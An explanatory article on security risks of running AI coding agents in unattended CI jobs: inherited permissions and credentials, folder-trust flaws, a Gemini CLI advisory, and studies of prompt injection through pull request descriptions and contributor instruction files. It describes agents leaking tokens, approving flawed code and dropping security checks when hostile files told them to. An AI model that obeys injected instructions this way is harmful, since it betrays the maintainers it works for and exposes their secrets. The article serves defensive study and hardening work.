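Codex also lets scripts resume the last session or one with a given ID. OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether resuming a session also restores its approvals. The `--ephemeral` flag in Codex and the `--no-session-persistence` flag in Claude Code stop a run from saving its session to disk, so no later job can resume it.

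### Credentials left on the machine

On Linux, Claude Code stores its login credentials in a file that only the user's account can read. The agent's shell commands run under that account, so they can read the file too unless a sandbox or some other barrier prevents it.

An unattended run also takes credentials from its environment without asking. *Environment variables*, a copy of Anthropic's reference, says that an interactive session asks once before using an API key found there instead of the user's subscription, while an unattended run always uses the key. A nightly job can therefore be billed to a key that somebody set for an experiment.

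Copilot CLI looks for a token in `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN`, then `GH_TOKEN`, then `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If an engineer has left a personal token in `GH_TOKEN` on a runner, Copilot CLI uses it instead of a short-lived token that the job supplies in `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The job then authenticates as the engineer, even though she isn't mentioned in its workflow file.

By default, `codex exec` reuses the login saved on the machine. OpenAI recommends an API key for CI, but also describes how to use a person's account on a trusted runner. Codex refreshes the login file as it works, and the job keeps the updated file for the next run, so access can continue long after the person last logged in. OpenAI says not to do this for public or open-source repositories.

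GitHub's development kit for Copilot is stricter. It never saves a user's own model-provider keys to disk, so a program that resumes a session has to supply them again.

### One command on three machines

Suppose the maintainers start the style-fixing job with the same Claude Code command on a laptop, on a self-hosted runner that has been in use for a year, and in a fresh container. The command selects `dontAsk` mode and declares the two rules the job needs, one for the style checker and one for edits in `src`. It doesn't use bare mode. The project's committed settings also allow `npm test`.

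On the laptop, the developer has trusted the project and saved a rule for `git push`. On the runner, an engineer once opened the project interactively to investigate a failure, accepted the trust dialog and stayed logged in. The runner account's user settings also include `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, because someone else added it for a different job. The container has only a new clone of the repository and an API key that the job supplies.

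| Permission or credential | Laptop | Long-lived runner | Fresh container |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm run lint` and edits in `src`, declared in the command | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `npm test`, from the committed settings | Allowed | Allowed, because of the engineer's trust decision | Denied, with a warning about missing trust |
| `git push`, from the developer's saved answer | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
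| `npm publish`, from the runner account's settings | Denied | Allowed | Denied |
| Stored login to the model provider | The developer's | The engineer's | None |

The maintainers deliberately left out `git push`, but that exclusion holds only for the runner and the container. An allowed command can still fail for lack of credentials. For example, `npm publish` releases nothing unless the runner has a login for the package registry, though a machine that already publishes packages may well have one.

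The long-lived runner is the hardest of these machines to reason about. The developer may remember what she approved on her own laptop, but several people have changed the runner for different jobs, and possibly none of them is watching this one. Cleaning the project folder between jobs can remove rules saved inside it, but leaves the runner account's user settings, trust records and logins, which are in the home directory.

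A fresh container drops these earlier decisions unless its image contains them. If the maintainers built the image with a trust record for the project's path, `npm test` would be allowed there too. Anthropic's cloud sessions also work from a fresh clone and don't read the developer's user or local settings. A session with a single repository normally reads the settings committed to it, so a team can share permissions through the project.

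### The case for inheriting settings

A committed settings file gives everyone who clones the project the same permissions, hooks and plugins. If each script had its own copy of the team's rules, the copies would gradually diverge. With the shared file, a developer can reproduce a failed nightly job on her laptop without first working out which options the script omits. The project's instruction file also helps, because an agent given the team's conventions makes fewer edits that somebody has to undo.

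Inherited settings can restrict what a run is allowed to do as well as expand it. A deny rule protects every run that loads it, including runs started by people who don't know the rule exists, and a hook can block edits to a file that no agent should change. A script that ignores all the settings on the machine loses these protections too.

The argument is much stronger for committed settings than for personal ones. A team can review a committed rule along with the code, and the rule is the same on every machine where the project is trusted. A rule that one developer saved to avoid a prompt has neither advantage, so there is little reason to make a scheduled job depend on it.

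### Bare mode

Anthropic recommends starting scripted runs of Claude Code with `--bare`. In this mode the harness doesn't search for hooks, skills (saved instructions for particular tasks), custom commands, sub-agents, plugins or MCP servers, and it doesn't load the agent's automatic memory or CLAUDE.md. It also never reads the stored login or the system keychain, so a run that uses Anthropic's service needs an API key or a helper program that supplies one. The agent gets the shell and the tools for reading and editing files, and the script has to provide anything else.

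The documentation doesn't state whether bare mode also drops saved allow rules. Anthropic's reference for the flag lists what it skips, and permission rules aren't on the list. Environment variables and certain login helpers from the project's settings files still apply. The entry for safe mode, a troubleshooting option, says that login, model selection, built-in tools and permissions work normally there, "which differs from `--bare`". That remark doesn't show that permissions differ in bare mode, because it could refer only to login, which does differ. Until maintainers have tested this, it is safer to assume that a saved rule for `git push` still works.

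They have clearer ways to exclude such a rule. With `--setting-sources project`, Claude Code skips the user and local files, which hold the developer's saved rules. The stricter `--restricted` loads only the organisation's managed settings and whatever the script passes with `--settings`. It also removes the shell tool unless the command names it, so the style-fixing job would have to name it to run its checker.

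Bare mode will become the default for unattended runs in a future release, but Anthropic hasn't said when. A script that relies on a stored login should then fail visibly, and its owner can supply a key. But a script that relies on CLAUDE.md or a protective hook would keep running without it, and nobody might notice for some time. Maintainers can prepare by adding `--bare` now, passing the instructions the job needs, and replacing each protective hook with a deny rule where one can set the same limit.

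## Should an unattended run trust the folder it starts in?

The style-fixing job checks out a pull request before it starts the agent, so the project settings in its folder may be the contributor's version. If the harness loads them, a stranger has helped configure an agent that runs with the maintainers' credentials. A nightly job on the main branch is much less worrying because a maintainer has reviewed the settings files it loads. The folder's path can be the same in both jobs, so a trust record tied to the path would apply to both.

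### What trust lets a project start

Google's documentation says that in an untrusted folder, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings file and `.env` files, connects to no MCP servers and loads no custom commands. The `.env` files hold environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. Gemini CLI can use all of these once somebody trusts the folder.

A folder's configuration can start a program before the model does anything. The harness starts a local MCP server at the beginning of a session so that the server's tools are ready, even if the model never calls them. As with hooks, permission rules don't control whether it starts. Utevsky, in *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report for the security company Adversa AI, points out that such a server runs outside any sandbox with all the user's privileges, so it can read login keys and other projects on the same machine.

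Environment variables are a less obvious way for a repository to get its own code run. Datadog Security Labs found that Claude Code automatically runs Git at startup to gather information about the repository. A trusted project's settings could use an environment variable to change where the system looked for Git, so Claude Code ran a program from the repository instead. Datadog doubts that a list of forbidden variables could ever be complete, since any program can use its environment to decide what to execute.

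Datadog Security Labs tested Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 in projects that a user had already trusted. The tests therefore show how much accepting the trust dialog permits, and neither test bypassed it.

Attackers already exploit this. Datadog cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. The editor VS Code then ran a task from those projects. Datadog also cites three malicious packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

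### How Gemini CLI came to trust CI folders automatically

Until April 2026, Gemini CLI trusted the folder whenever it detected an unattended run. The function that checks trust returned "trusted" without looking up any saved decision. It recognised an unattended run by variables that CI services set, or by the absence of a terminal. Code that Google published in February already did this. Skipping the check kept the job from stopping at a dialog that nobody could answer.

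In February, *fix(core): improve headless mode detection for flags and query args* (galz10, 2026) extended the shortcut to more runs. It was meant to remove a trust error that developers could still get when they passed a prompt on the command line in an untrusted folder. After the change, Gemini CLI also treated a run as unattended, and so trusted the folder, if the command contained a question, the `-p` flag or the `--yolo` flag, which approves tool calls automatically.

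Google's automated code reviewer examined the change twice. It suggested only removing duplicated code from the original. In the copy prepared for a preview release, Google's *fix(patch): cherry-pick 08e8eea* (2026), it reported a "critical security bypass" that could let hooks and environment variables from any directory take effect. A maintainer merged that copy the same day, February 12.

The reviewer recommended granting automatic trust only on verified signs of an unattended environment, such as the variable that marks a CI job. That would have protected developers at their terminals, but it would not have prevented the flaw Google announced in April. That flaw was in CI jobs, where trust was already automatic before the February change.

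On February 13, NTaylorMullen (2026) removed `--yolo` from headless-mode detection in *fix(core): ensure --yolo does not force headless mode*, because the flag had stopped people from starting interactive sessions. NTaylorMullen argued that the flag is "an approval mode, not an environment indicator". Other unattended runs still received trust automatically.

### The advisory of April 24

Google's advisory has the maximum severity score, 10.0. The score reflects that an attacker could act over the network, without an account and without any action by the victim, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public vulnerability database. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* also lists the advisory under its later identifier, CVE-2026-12537. The advisory covers two separate faults and credits researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security.

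The first was the automatic trust. If a CI job checked out a stranger's pull request, Gemini CLI loaded that person's settings and environment variables, which could lead to code execution on the runner. Novee, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), wrote that the commands ran on the host before the agent's sandbox had started. The attack needed no prompt injection and no decision by the model, according to Kovacs in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks*, so even a model that resisted every hostile instruction could not have prevented it.

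The second fault was in yolo mode. Maintainers could write an allowlist of particular shell commands, but in this mode Gemini CLI ignored which commands were named. A rule meant to permit only `echo`, which prints text, therefore permitted every shell command. An attacker did have to influence the model to exploit this, for example through text in a public issue that the agent was sorting.

Pillar examined that possibility in Google's own repositories. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack*, an attacker could have used the agent to extract secrets from the build environment, then obtained a token that could change Gemini CLI's own code. Every later user would then have downloaded the altered program. At least eight other Google repositories used the same vulnerable workflow template. SecurityWeek reports no actual compromise.

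Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI fixed both flaws. Unattended runs now need an explicit statement of trust before they load a project's configuration, and yolo mode respects fine-grained allowlists. Google's GitHub action installs the latest Gemini CLI by default, so many workflows would have got the fix without anyone editing them. Workflows that specified an older version kept the flaws until someone upgraded them.

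The fix also broke some jobs. Workflows that had depended on automatic trust could no longer load their project settings. Other jobs had allowlists that were too short, which hadn't mattered while yolo mode ignored them. Once the fix enforced those lists, they could block commands the jobs needed. OSV warns that such a workflow "may fail silently", so a maintainer might see a successful job and not realise that the agent had stopped running the tests.

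Google's descriptions of the new behaviour don't quite match. The advisory warns that affected pipelines will fail to load their project settings. The documentation for trusted folders describes a fatal error that ends the run, and only where someone has turned on the folder trust feature, which is off by default. Maintainers can find out which happens on their version by running their job once in a folder that nobody has trusted.

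### One variable for trusted and untrusted work

The advisory tells maintainers to set an environment variable to `true` if a workflow handles only trusted inputs, such as pull requests from trusted collaborators. If it handles untrusted inputs, they should first follow Google's hardening guidance and then set the same variable to `true`. Maintainers also need to check the variable's name, because the advisory calls it `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`, while Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* and the main documentation call it `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`.

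The hardening Google recommends is sensible. Google advises giving the job's token as few rights as possible, and warns that even a reduced token can be dangerous if it is allowed to control other workflows. It prefers a short list of tools for listing, reading and searching files, with a maintainer starting each review by hand and no such workflows running on forks.

Most of these steps limit what the model can do or how much an attacker gains from a stolen token. They do not stop a project's MCP server from starting once the folder is trusted, because the harness starts it without any action by the model. The maintainer could prevent that by starting each run by hand, provided they first check whether the pull request changes any agent configuration.

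For trusted inputs, setting the variable is a meaningful decision because it replaces a hidden default with a permission declared in the workflow file, where a reviewer can question it. For untrusted inputs, it is closer to a formality because the variable can be set to `true` without anyone doing the hardening, and the setting applies to every later pull request, including ones that add new configuration.

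Maintainers of untrusted workflows also have to declare trust in files they may not trust if they want a review at all. A person at a terminal can decline to trust a folder and keep working in Gemini CLI's restricted mode, but according to the documentation, an unattended run exits in an untrusted folder. An unattended mode that ran the agent but ignored the project's configuration would let maintainers get a review without declaring the files trusted.

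The new requirement is still better than automatic trust because it makes teams examine workflows they may have copied from a template and never reconsidered. It also fits Saltzer's preference for denying by default, since people notice when a job stops for lack of trust.

### Three ways to start in an unfamiliar folder

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor's command-line agent handle the missing dialog differently.

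| Harness | Unattended run in a folder that nobody has trusted | How the operator states trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with `-p` | Runs the project's hooks and connects its MCP servers | No statement needed |
| Gemini CLI since 0.39.1 | Stops with an error, if folder trust is on | `--skip-trust`, or the environment variable |
| Cursor CLI | Takes the trust decision from the command | `--trust` |

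Anthropic says trust verification is disabled for runs with `-p`. This lets a new job work the first time with the team's hooks in place, including any that block dangerous edits. Whoever wrote the command has arguably already chosen the folder, but that person may have been thinking of the project's main branch, and nothing in the command shows that a contributor's hooks may run too.

Claude Code also starts a project's hooks and MCP servers but does not apply the project's committed allow rules, even though the hooks and servers are the more direct danger. They don't need the model to run, whereas an allow rule does nothing until the model proposes a matching call.

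Cursor's `--trust` flag works only in unattended runs, as a reply in the forum thread *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)* confirms. A flag is easier to review than an environment variable because it appears in the command it affects, whereas somebody may have set the variable for the whole machine. However, trusting a parent folder in Cursor, as in Gemini CLI, also covers the repositories inside it.

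Suppose a contributor's pull request adds an MCP server to the project, and the style-fixing agent runs on that pull request. With `claude -p`, the server starts as soon as the job does, and neither `dontAsk` mode nor the two narrow allow rules prevent it. With Gemini CLI, the job stops if folder trust is on and no one has set the variable. If the maintainers respond by setting the variable in the workflow, servers added in later pull requests can start too, much as they do with `claude -p`.

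### Deciding trust before reading the project's settings

A harness with a good trust dialog can still fail if it reads the project's files too early. Claude Code had this fault until a fix that Utevsky dates to March 2026. Crosley explains that it read the project's settings before, rather than after, deciding whether to trust the folder. A setting committed to the repository could turn off permission checks, and the trust check passed automatically when those checks were off, so a repository could stop the trust dialog from appearing.

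Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53 by no longer accepting that setting from project files. Utevsky lists two related fixes. In October 2025, Anthropic stopped MCP servers from starting before the user answered the trust dialog. In January 2026, it stopped project settings from redirecting Claude Code's traffic to a server other than Anthropic's. He argues that Anthropic fixed the setting in each report without reviewing every project setting that can allow more to run.

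Crosley describes another fault, from April, in how Claude Code chose the saved trust record for a folder. The record depends on the repository's path, and in a worktree, Git finds the main repository through a small pointer file. A file in the folder could therefore influence which earlier decision Claude Code looked up.

The harness should therefore decide whether to trust a folder using only information from outside it, such as a saved record, the organisation's settings or the command that starts the run. If finding the record requires reading a file in the folder, the harness has to verify the information in that file. It should load settings, start servers or apply environment variables only after deciding to trust the folder. The sandbox should also be in place before these steps, because project configuration in Gemini CLI could run commands before its protection took effect.

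Correct ordering would not have fixed Gemini CLI's automatic trust, however, because Gemini CLI trusted every folder in CI, regardless of what the project contained.

### What somebody agrees to by trusting a folder

Utevsky tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, and found that all four could start a project's MCP servers as soon as a user accepted the trust dialog, where yes was the preselected answer. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, and Cursor CLI warned about MCP servers without listing them. Claude Code and Copilot CLI showed only a general question about trusting the folder.

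Before version 2.1, according to Utevsky, Claude Code's trust dialog warned that the project's MCP file could execute code and offered to trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled. The version he tested, 2.1.129, had neither the warning nor that option. A project could also commit settings that approved its own servers, so accepting the general trust prompt was enough to start them.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to preventing. It held that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's whole configuration. Utevsky grants that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that few people would understand "trust this folder" as permission to run programs with access to everything else in their account. The old dialog supports his argument, because Anthropic had previously considered the warning worth showing.

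The reply is harder to apply in CI, because nobody accepts a dialog there. Anthropic's official GitHub action starts Claude Code without a dialog and enables the project's MCP servers itself. When Utevsky tested this in a repository he controlled, a server defined in the project sent the runner's environment variables, including a secret he had planted, to an outside address. The closest thing to consent was the maintainer's decision to install the action, which came before the pull request existed.

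Anthropic now documents this behaviour and plans to make bare mode the default for runs with `-p`, which would stop a project's hooks and servers from starting automatically.

OpenAI had already added a second approval for hooks in Codex, beyond trusting the project. Datadog reports that version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects, and that version 0.129.0 began skipping each new or changed hook definition until the user had reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. In Datadog's later test, a trusted project's MCP server still started without any such review, so a malicious project could use an MCP server to get the same result as a hook.

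Utevsky recommends that harnesses ignore any project setting that approves the project's own servers, and that they ask about each server separately, with "no" as the default. Teams would lose some convenience, since each developer would have to approve shared servers once. For CI, where a better dialog can't help, he advises running the agent only on branches whose commits someone has reviewed, and keeping production secrets off the runner. He also suggests a check that fails when a pull request changes the MCP file, so that someone has to review it first.

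That check covers only one file, and Datadog's findings suggest that reviewers will struggle to list every file that matters. Git can also run programs from a project. The Hacker News describes a flaw in Cursor before version 2.5 that let an agent's routine Git operation trigger a hook hidden in a nested repository. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

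For the style-fixing job, the maintainers can supply the agent's settings from the workflow and load none from the pull request. This prevents a contributor's hooks and servers from starting before the model does, but the contributor's code can still run on the runner because the pull request can redefine `npm run lint`. The job therefore still needs a sandbox for that command and a token that could do little damage if stolen.

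## How far can outsiders steer an agent that runs under a project's permissions?

The maintainers of the style-fixing job can refuse to load settings from a contributor's pull request, but the agent still has to read the code it is meant to fix. Many jobs also give it the pull request's title and description. A contributor can put instructions for the agent in any of these places, and if the agent follows them, it does so with permissions the maintainers declared for their own purposes.

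### The event that starts the job

How much an outsider can gain depends partly on the trigger in the workflow file. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, `pull_request_target` gives jobs for pull requests from forks access to secrets and usually a token with write access. The ordinary trigger gives such jobs only a read-only token. A `workflow_run` job, which starts after another workflow, can also read secrets, even if the earlier workflow could not.

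The agent's provider key is a secret, so maintainers who want automatic reviews of outside contributions have a reason to choose the riskier trigger. They don't have that choice with issues. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a public project, and a job that sorts new issues runs with whatever permissions its workflow file gives it.

### Text in the request and files on the branch

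A contributor's text can reach the model in two ways. The workflow may copy the pull request's description into the prompt, where the model reads it as part of the task. The contributor can also add or change an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, on the proposed branch. These files normally hold the project's conventions, so the harness loads them as guidance from the project's owner before the agent reads the contribution.

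In a job that checks out the pull request, the harness loads the contributor's version of the instruction file and presents it in the same way as the owner's, so a stranger writes part of the instructions for the agent that reviews their code. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Anthropic's GitHub action even told the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. They point out that a model can learn to refuse a suspicious request in a description but cannot tell a contributor's instruction file from the owner's once the harness has loaded it.

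### Testing both routes on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to measure how much the route matters. For each test, it creates a new GitHub repository, installs a workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, and lets GitHub run the job. It then checks the result, such as whether a token appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository. When the attack targeted the agent's judgment, a second model graded the review and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

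Simulated tests missed most of the attacks that worked in real GitHub jobs. Of 14 successful attempts, AgentDojo missed ten, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. Their simulated machines lacked the credentials that a real runner holds. A live test can also rule out an attack. One attack moved a project's release tag in all five runs from the owner's account, but it failed from a fork, where the job never started because GitHub did not supply information that the workflow required.

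The study covered eleven attacks on five workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 worked with at least one model. Some attacks aimed to steal credentials. By default, the step that copies the code onto the runner also stores the job's token there, so an agent that can read files may find it and post it in its review.

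Other attacks only tried to make the agent overlook something. In one, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. It also added a CLAUDE.md file with a note that a separate team handled such comparisons. In its review, Claude described the comparison as handled appropriately and raised only minor issues. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw. No permission rule could have stopped this attack, because the agent only wrote a review.

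| Model | Attacks that worked through request text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
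| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models followed the hostile instruction files. For those seven, Isbarov and colleagues made 14 comparisons in which the same content arrived by each route. The attack worked only through the instruction file in ten comparisons, and both ways in the other four. For example, all three Gemini models ignored a request for the provider's key in the pull request description but complied in every run when the same request was in GEMINI.md.

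Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the table, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both instruction files. Two attacks per model are too few to show whether more capable models resist better.

The table leaves out an attack that worked against all four providers, including with Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker opens a pull request with a very long description, which makes the agent do a lot of expensive work. One such pull request had a measured cost of $1.11, so a hundred could cost the project about $111. Resistance to hostile instructions doesn't prevent this, because the agent is only doing its normal job at length.

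The workflow triggers limit how far these results apply. The researchers changed Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` so that pull requests from forks could access the workflow's secrets. They kept the ordinary trigger for the Claude and Codex reviews, under which GitHub withholds the provider's key from forks. The Claude and Codex results therefore apply most directly to projects that have found another way to give the agent a key.

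### What five runs can show

The researchers ran each attack five times with each model, and on GitHub every set of five runs either all succeeded or all failed. Five runs are too few to show that an attack always or never works, because the 95% confidence interval for the per-run success rate extends up to 43% after five failures and down to 57% after five successes.

This matters more for the failures, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, an attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. Someone who opened twenty pull requests would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

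To check whether the results depended on exact wording, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each route, then ran each paraphrase once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the instruction-file versions worked and all the description versions failed. The original results are therefore less likely to have been a quirk of phrasing, at least for that model.

The researchers also tried two of the Claude Code attacks on other platforms, using workflows they wrote themselves. Attacks through the instruction file worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. On GitLab, as on GitHub, attacks through the description failed. On Hugging Face, they stole a token in all five runs and manipulated the review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate request text from the owner's guidance,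 but they did not examine it.

### Newer models

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) tested newer models on real attacks posted on GitHub. They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that an agent receives but the rendered page hides from people. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half addressed an agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had read the workflow first. The search did not cover attacks in plain view, so the true number is probably higher.

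They then gave all 43 to five models with simulated tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra followed none of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight. Seven of the eight targeted agents that sort new issues, high-volume work for which maintainers are likely to pick a small, cheap model.

Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, so the attack failed but the project would not have got its review either. Each model gave only one response per attack, and attacks that need several steps might succeed more often in a real job. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that a description imitating the record of earlier tool calls could lead Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to merge a change without reviewing it.

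There is less evidence on how newer models treat instruction files. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates attacks on 12 harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, with models that included GPT-5.5. The attacks move hostile text from a less trusted source, such as a web page, into a more trusted or longer-lasting one, such as an instruction file. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) covers agents that write code instead of reviewing it. The researchers planted files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering, and gave 36 programming tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and to another harness, OpenCode, with two Chinese models.

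The share of secure solutions changed by between minus 8 and plus 6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Each task was run only once, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The file did sometimes influence the work. In one task, Claude Code reported that it had left out checks "as the project's CLAUDE.md asks", and the result was insecure. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode almost never did. Disclosing the file's influence protects an unattended job only if somebody reads the message before using the code.

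None of these studies repeats GitInject's paired comparison on the newer models. Fairly good evidence shows that these models resist hostile text in a request, but it doesn't show that they also resist a contributor's instruction file.

### What each countermeasure costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested several changes to the workflows against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also ran five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a gap in the tests, to see how much useful work each change prevented.

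| Change to the workflow | Ordinary tasks still completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't store the job's token on the runner | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 | 3 |
| These three changes together | 4 | 2 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four changes | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

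Maintainers can add one line to the workflow file to stop the checkout step from storing the token. This had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason to leave it out, but it protects only that token. One of the remaining attacks recovered the provider's key from the memory of the running Gemini CLI program, and others tried to manipulate the agent's judgment or run up the project's bill.

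Restricting the agent's tools blocked the thefts that relied on shell commands, including the theft of the provider's key. It also blocked one ordinary task that needed the shell. The four attacks on the agent's judgment still worked, because a reviewer can overlook a flaw without using any tool.

Removing Markdown files takes away the contributor's instruction file, along with any legitimate documentation in the pull request. The cost attack and the two attacks through the description still worked. The filter will also need upkeep, because harnesses keep adding ways to configure an agent. Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from TOML files, which a Markdown filter would miss. A narrower filter that only blocks changes in new pull requests could also miss a hostile instruction file merged earlier.

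Maintainers could instead replace the contributor's configuration with the version from the project's own branch. Anthropic's documentation says its main GitHub action does this, although its lower-level base action does not. This seems better than deleting the files, because the agent keeps the team's conventions and can still review a proposed change to them. Maintainers should check that the restored files include every instruction file their harness reads. Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors before publication and warn that any individual result may have changed since then.

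The first three changes together stopped all but two attacks, the cost attack and a description that persuaded the agent to approve a flawed change. The researchers recommend this combination for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions. Taking away the agent's power to merge doesn't fix a bad review. In their study, all nine attacks still achieved their original aim without that power, although a person would have to accept the agent's recommendation before the code went in.

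### Who may start the job

The trusted-author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from people outside the trusted list, but it does not make the agent harder to fool. A project that receives most of its changes from outsiders would lose more than the score of four out of five suggests, since none of them would get an automatic review.

By default, only people with write access to the repository can start OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, though maintainers can list others. OpenAI also advises maintainers to prefer trusted events or explicit approvals. OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review*, a workflow for router software, starts a review only when an owner, member or collaborator asks for one in a comment.

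Most ready-made actions don't let maintainers restrict who can call them. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions and found only 21 that do. Some of the 1,033 contain no language model, but the share is below 3% even without those. The share is higher among workflows in use, because the 21 include the popular actions from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's alone appeared in 5,212 of the 13,392 workflows in the study.

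Maintainers can also turn a control off. OpenAI's own workflow for labelling issues in the Codex project let any GitHub user start it. That made sense for a job meant to handle reports from the public, but it meant the caller check no longer kept strangers away from the agent.

When a maintainer must approve each outside contributor's run, every attack in GitInject fails if the maintainer refuses, because the agent never starts. If the maintainer approves, the agent has the same permissions and reads the same text as it would without the approval step. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat approval as a different way of deploying the agent and don't score it in their comparison.

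The value of the approval depends on what the maintainer reads before giving it. Approving every run without looking delays the work and adds no protection. A maintainer who checks the description, the instruction files and the code can catch an attack, but has then done part of the review that the agent was meant to save them.

The text must also stay the same after the maintainer has checked it. Jha reports in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that after a maintainer had authorised a run, it could take in new text from someone who had no right to start it.

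### From the agent's answer into a later script

Restricting the agent's tools doesn't help if another program carries out what the agent writes. Wang and colleagues study this problem together with ordinary prompt injection and call both "agentic workflow injection". In what they call the prompt-to-agent route, a stranger's text enters the prompt and steers what the agent does with its own tools. In the prompt-to-script route, the text influences the model's answer, and a later step in the workflow acts on that answer.

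OpenAI's issue-labelling workflow put the issue's title and text into the prompt and asked Codex for a list of labels. A second job then read the list and applied the labels. Anyone who opened an issue could try to make Codex misuse its tools, or could try to influence the list and so change which labels the second job applied.

The harness's permission rules don't apply to that second job, because it is an ordinary script. This also affects the style-fixing job, where a separate step delivers the agent's edits so that the agent never needs permission to push. The separation is still worthwhile, but the delivery step should accept changes only in the expected folder and should never run agent-written text as part of a command.

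Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program to find both routes by reading workflow files without running them. It marks text that outsiders control, such as an issue's title, and follows it through the workflow. If marked text enters a model's prompt, TaintAWI marks the model's answer too, since it can't predict what the model will write. It reports a problem when marked text reaches an agent's prompt or a marked answer reaches a script that can change something.

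TaintAWI found such a path in 881 of the 13,392 workflows. It discarded 362 because an effective check on the caller blocked the path, leaving 519 reports. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and confirmed that an outsider could exploit 496. By publication, 24 of their reports had been accepted or fixed, though many of the affected projects offered no private way to report a security problem.

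Most of the 496 cases involve scripts that handle a model's answer, not autonomous agents. The prompt-to-script route appears in 419 cases and the prompt-to-agent route in 103, with 26 containing both. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, accounts for 393. The model in those workflows may have no tools, but the script that handles its answer still has the job's permissions.

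Many maintainers had probably copied the fault from an official GitHub template for summarising issues. The template inserted the model's answer directly into a shell command, so a manipulated answer could run as code. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI reported still used the old version. One of Google's example workflows had a subtler fault. Its script checked that the model's labels were valid but not that the issue number was right, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. Google has since fixed it.

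The researchers recommend that scripts accept only values from a fixed list, which is sound if the restriction covers every value the script uses. They also recommend that prompts contain an issue's number instead of its text. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads them when it looks up the issue. TaintAWI follows only text from GitHub events, so its count doesn't include the danger from instruction files.

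Comments can similarly mislead a later program when projects use them to record decisions. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker. The researchers didn't test whether the programs that read these markers check who wrote them, and they saw no attack that copied a real marker. They recommend that projects accept markers only from trusted accounts, and that anything that grants permission use a visible label or status that only maintainers can set.

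### The Cline release of February 2026

An incident at Cline shows how a stranger's influence over a minor job can spread to an important one. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added a workflow in December 2025 that used Anthropic's action to sort new issues. The workflow's settings let any GitHub user start the agent and gave the agent a shell. The company later described this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

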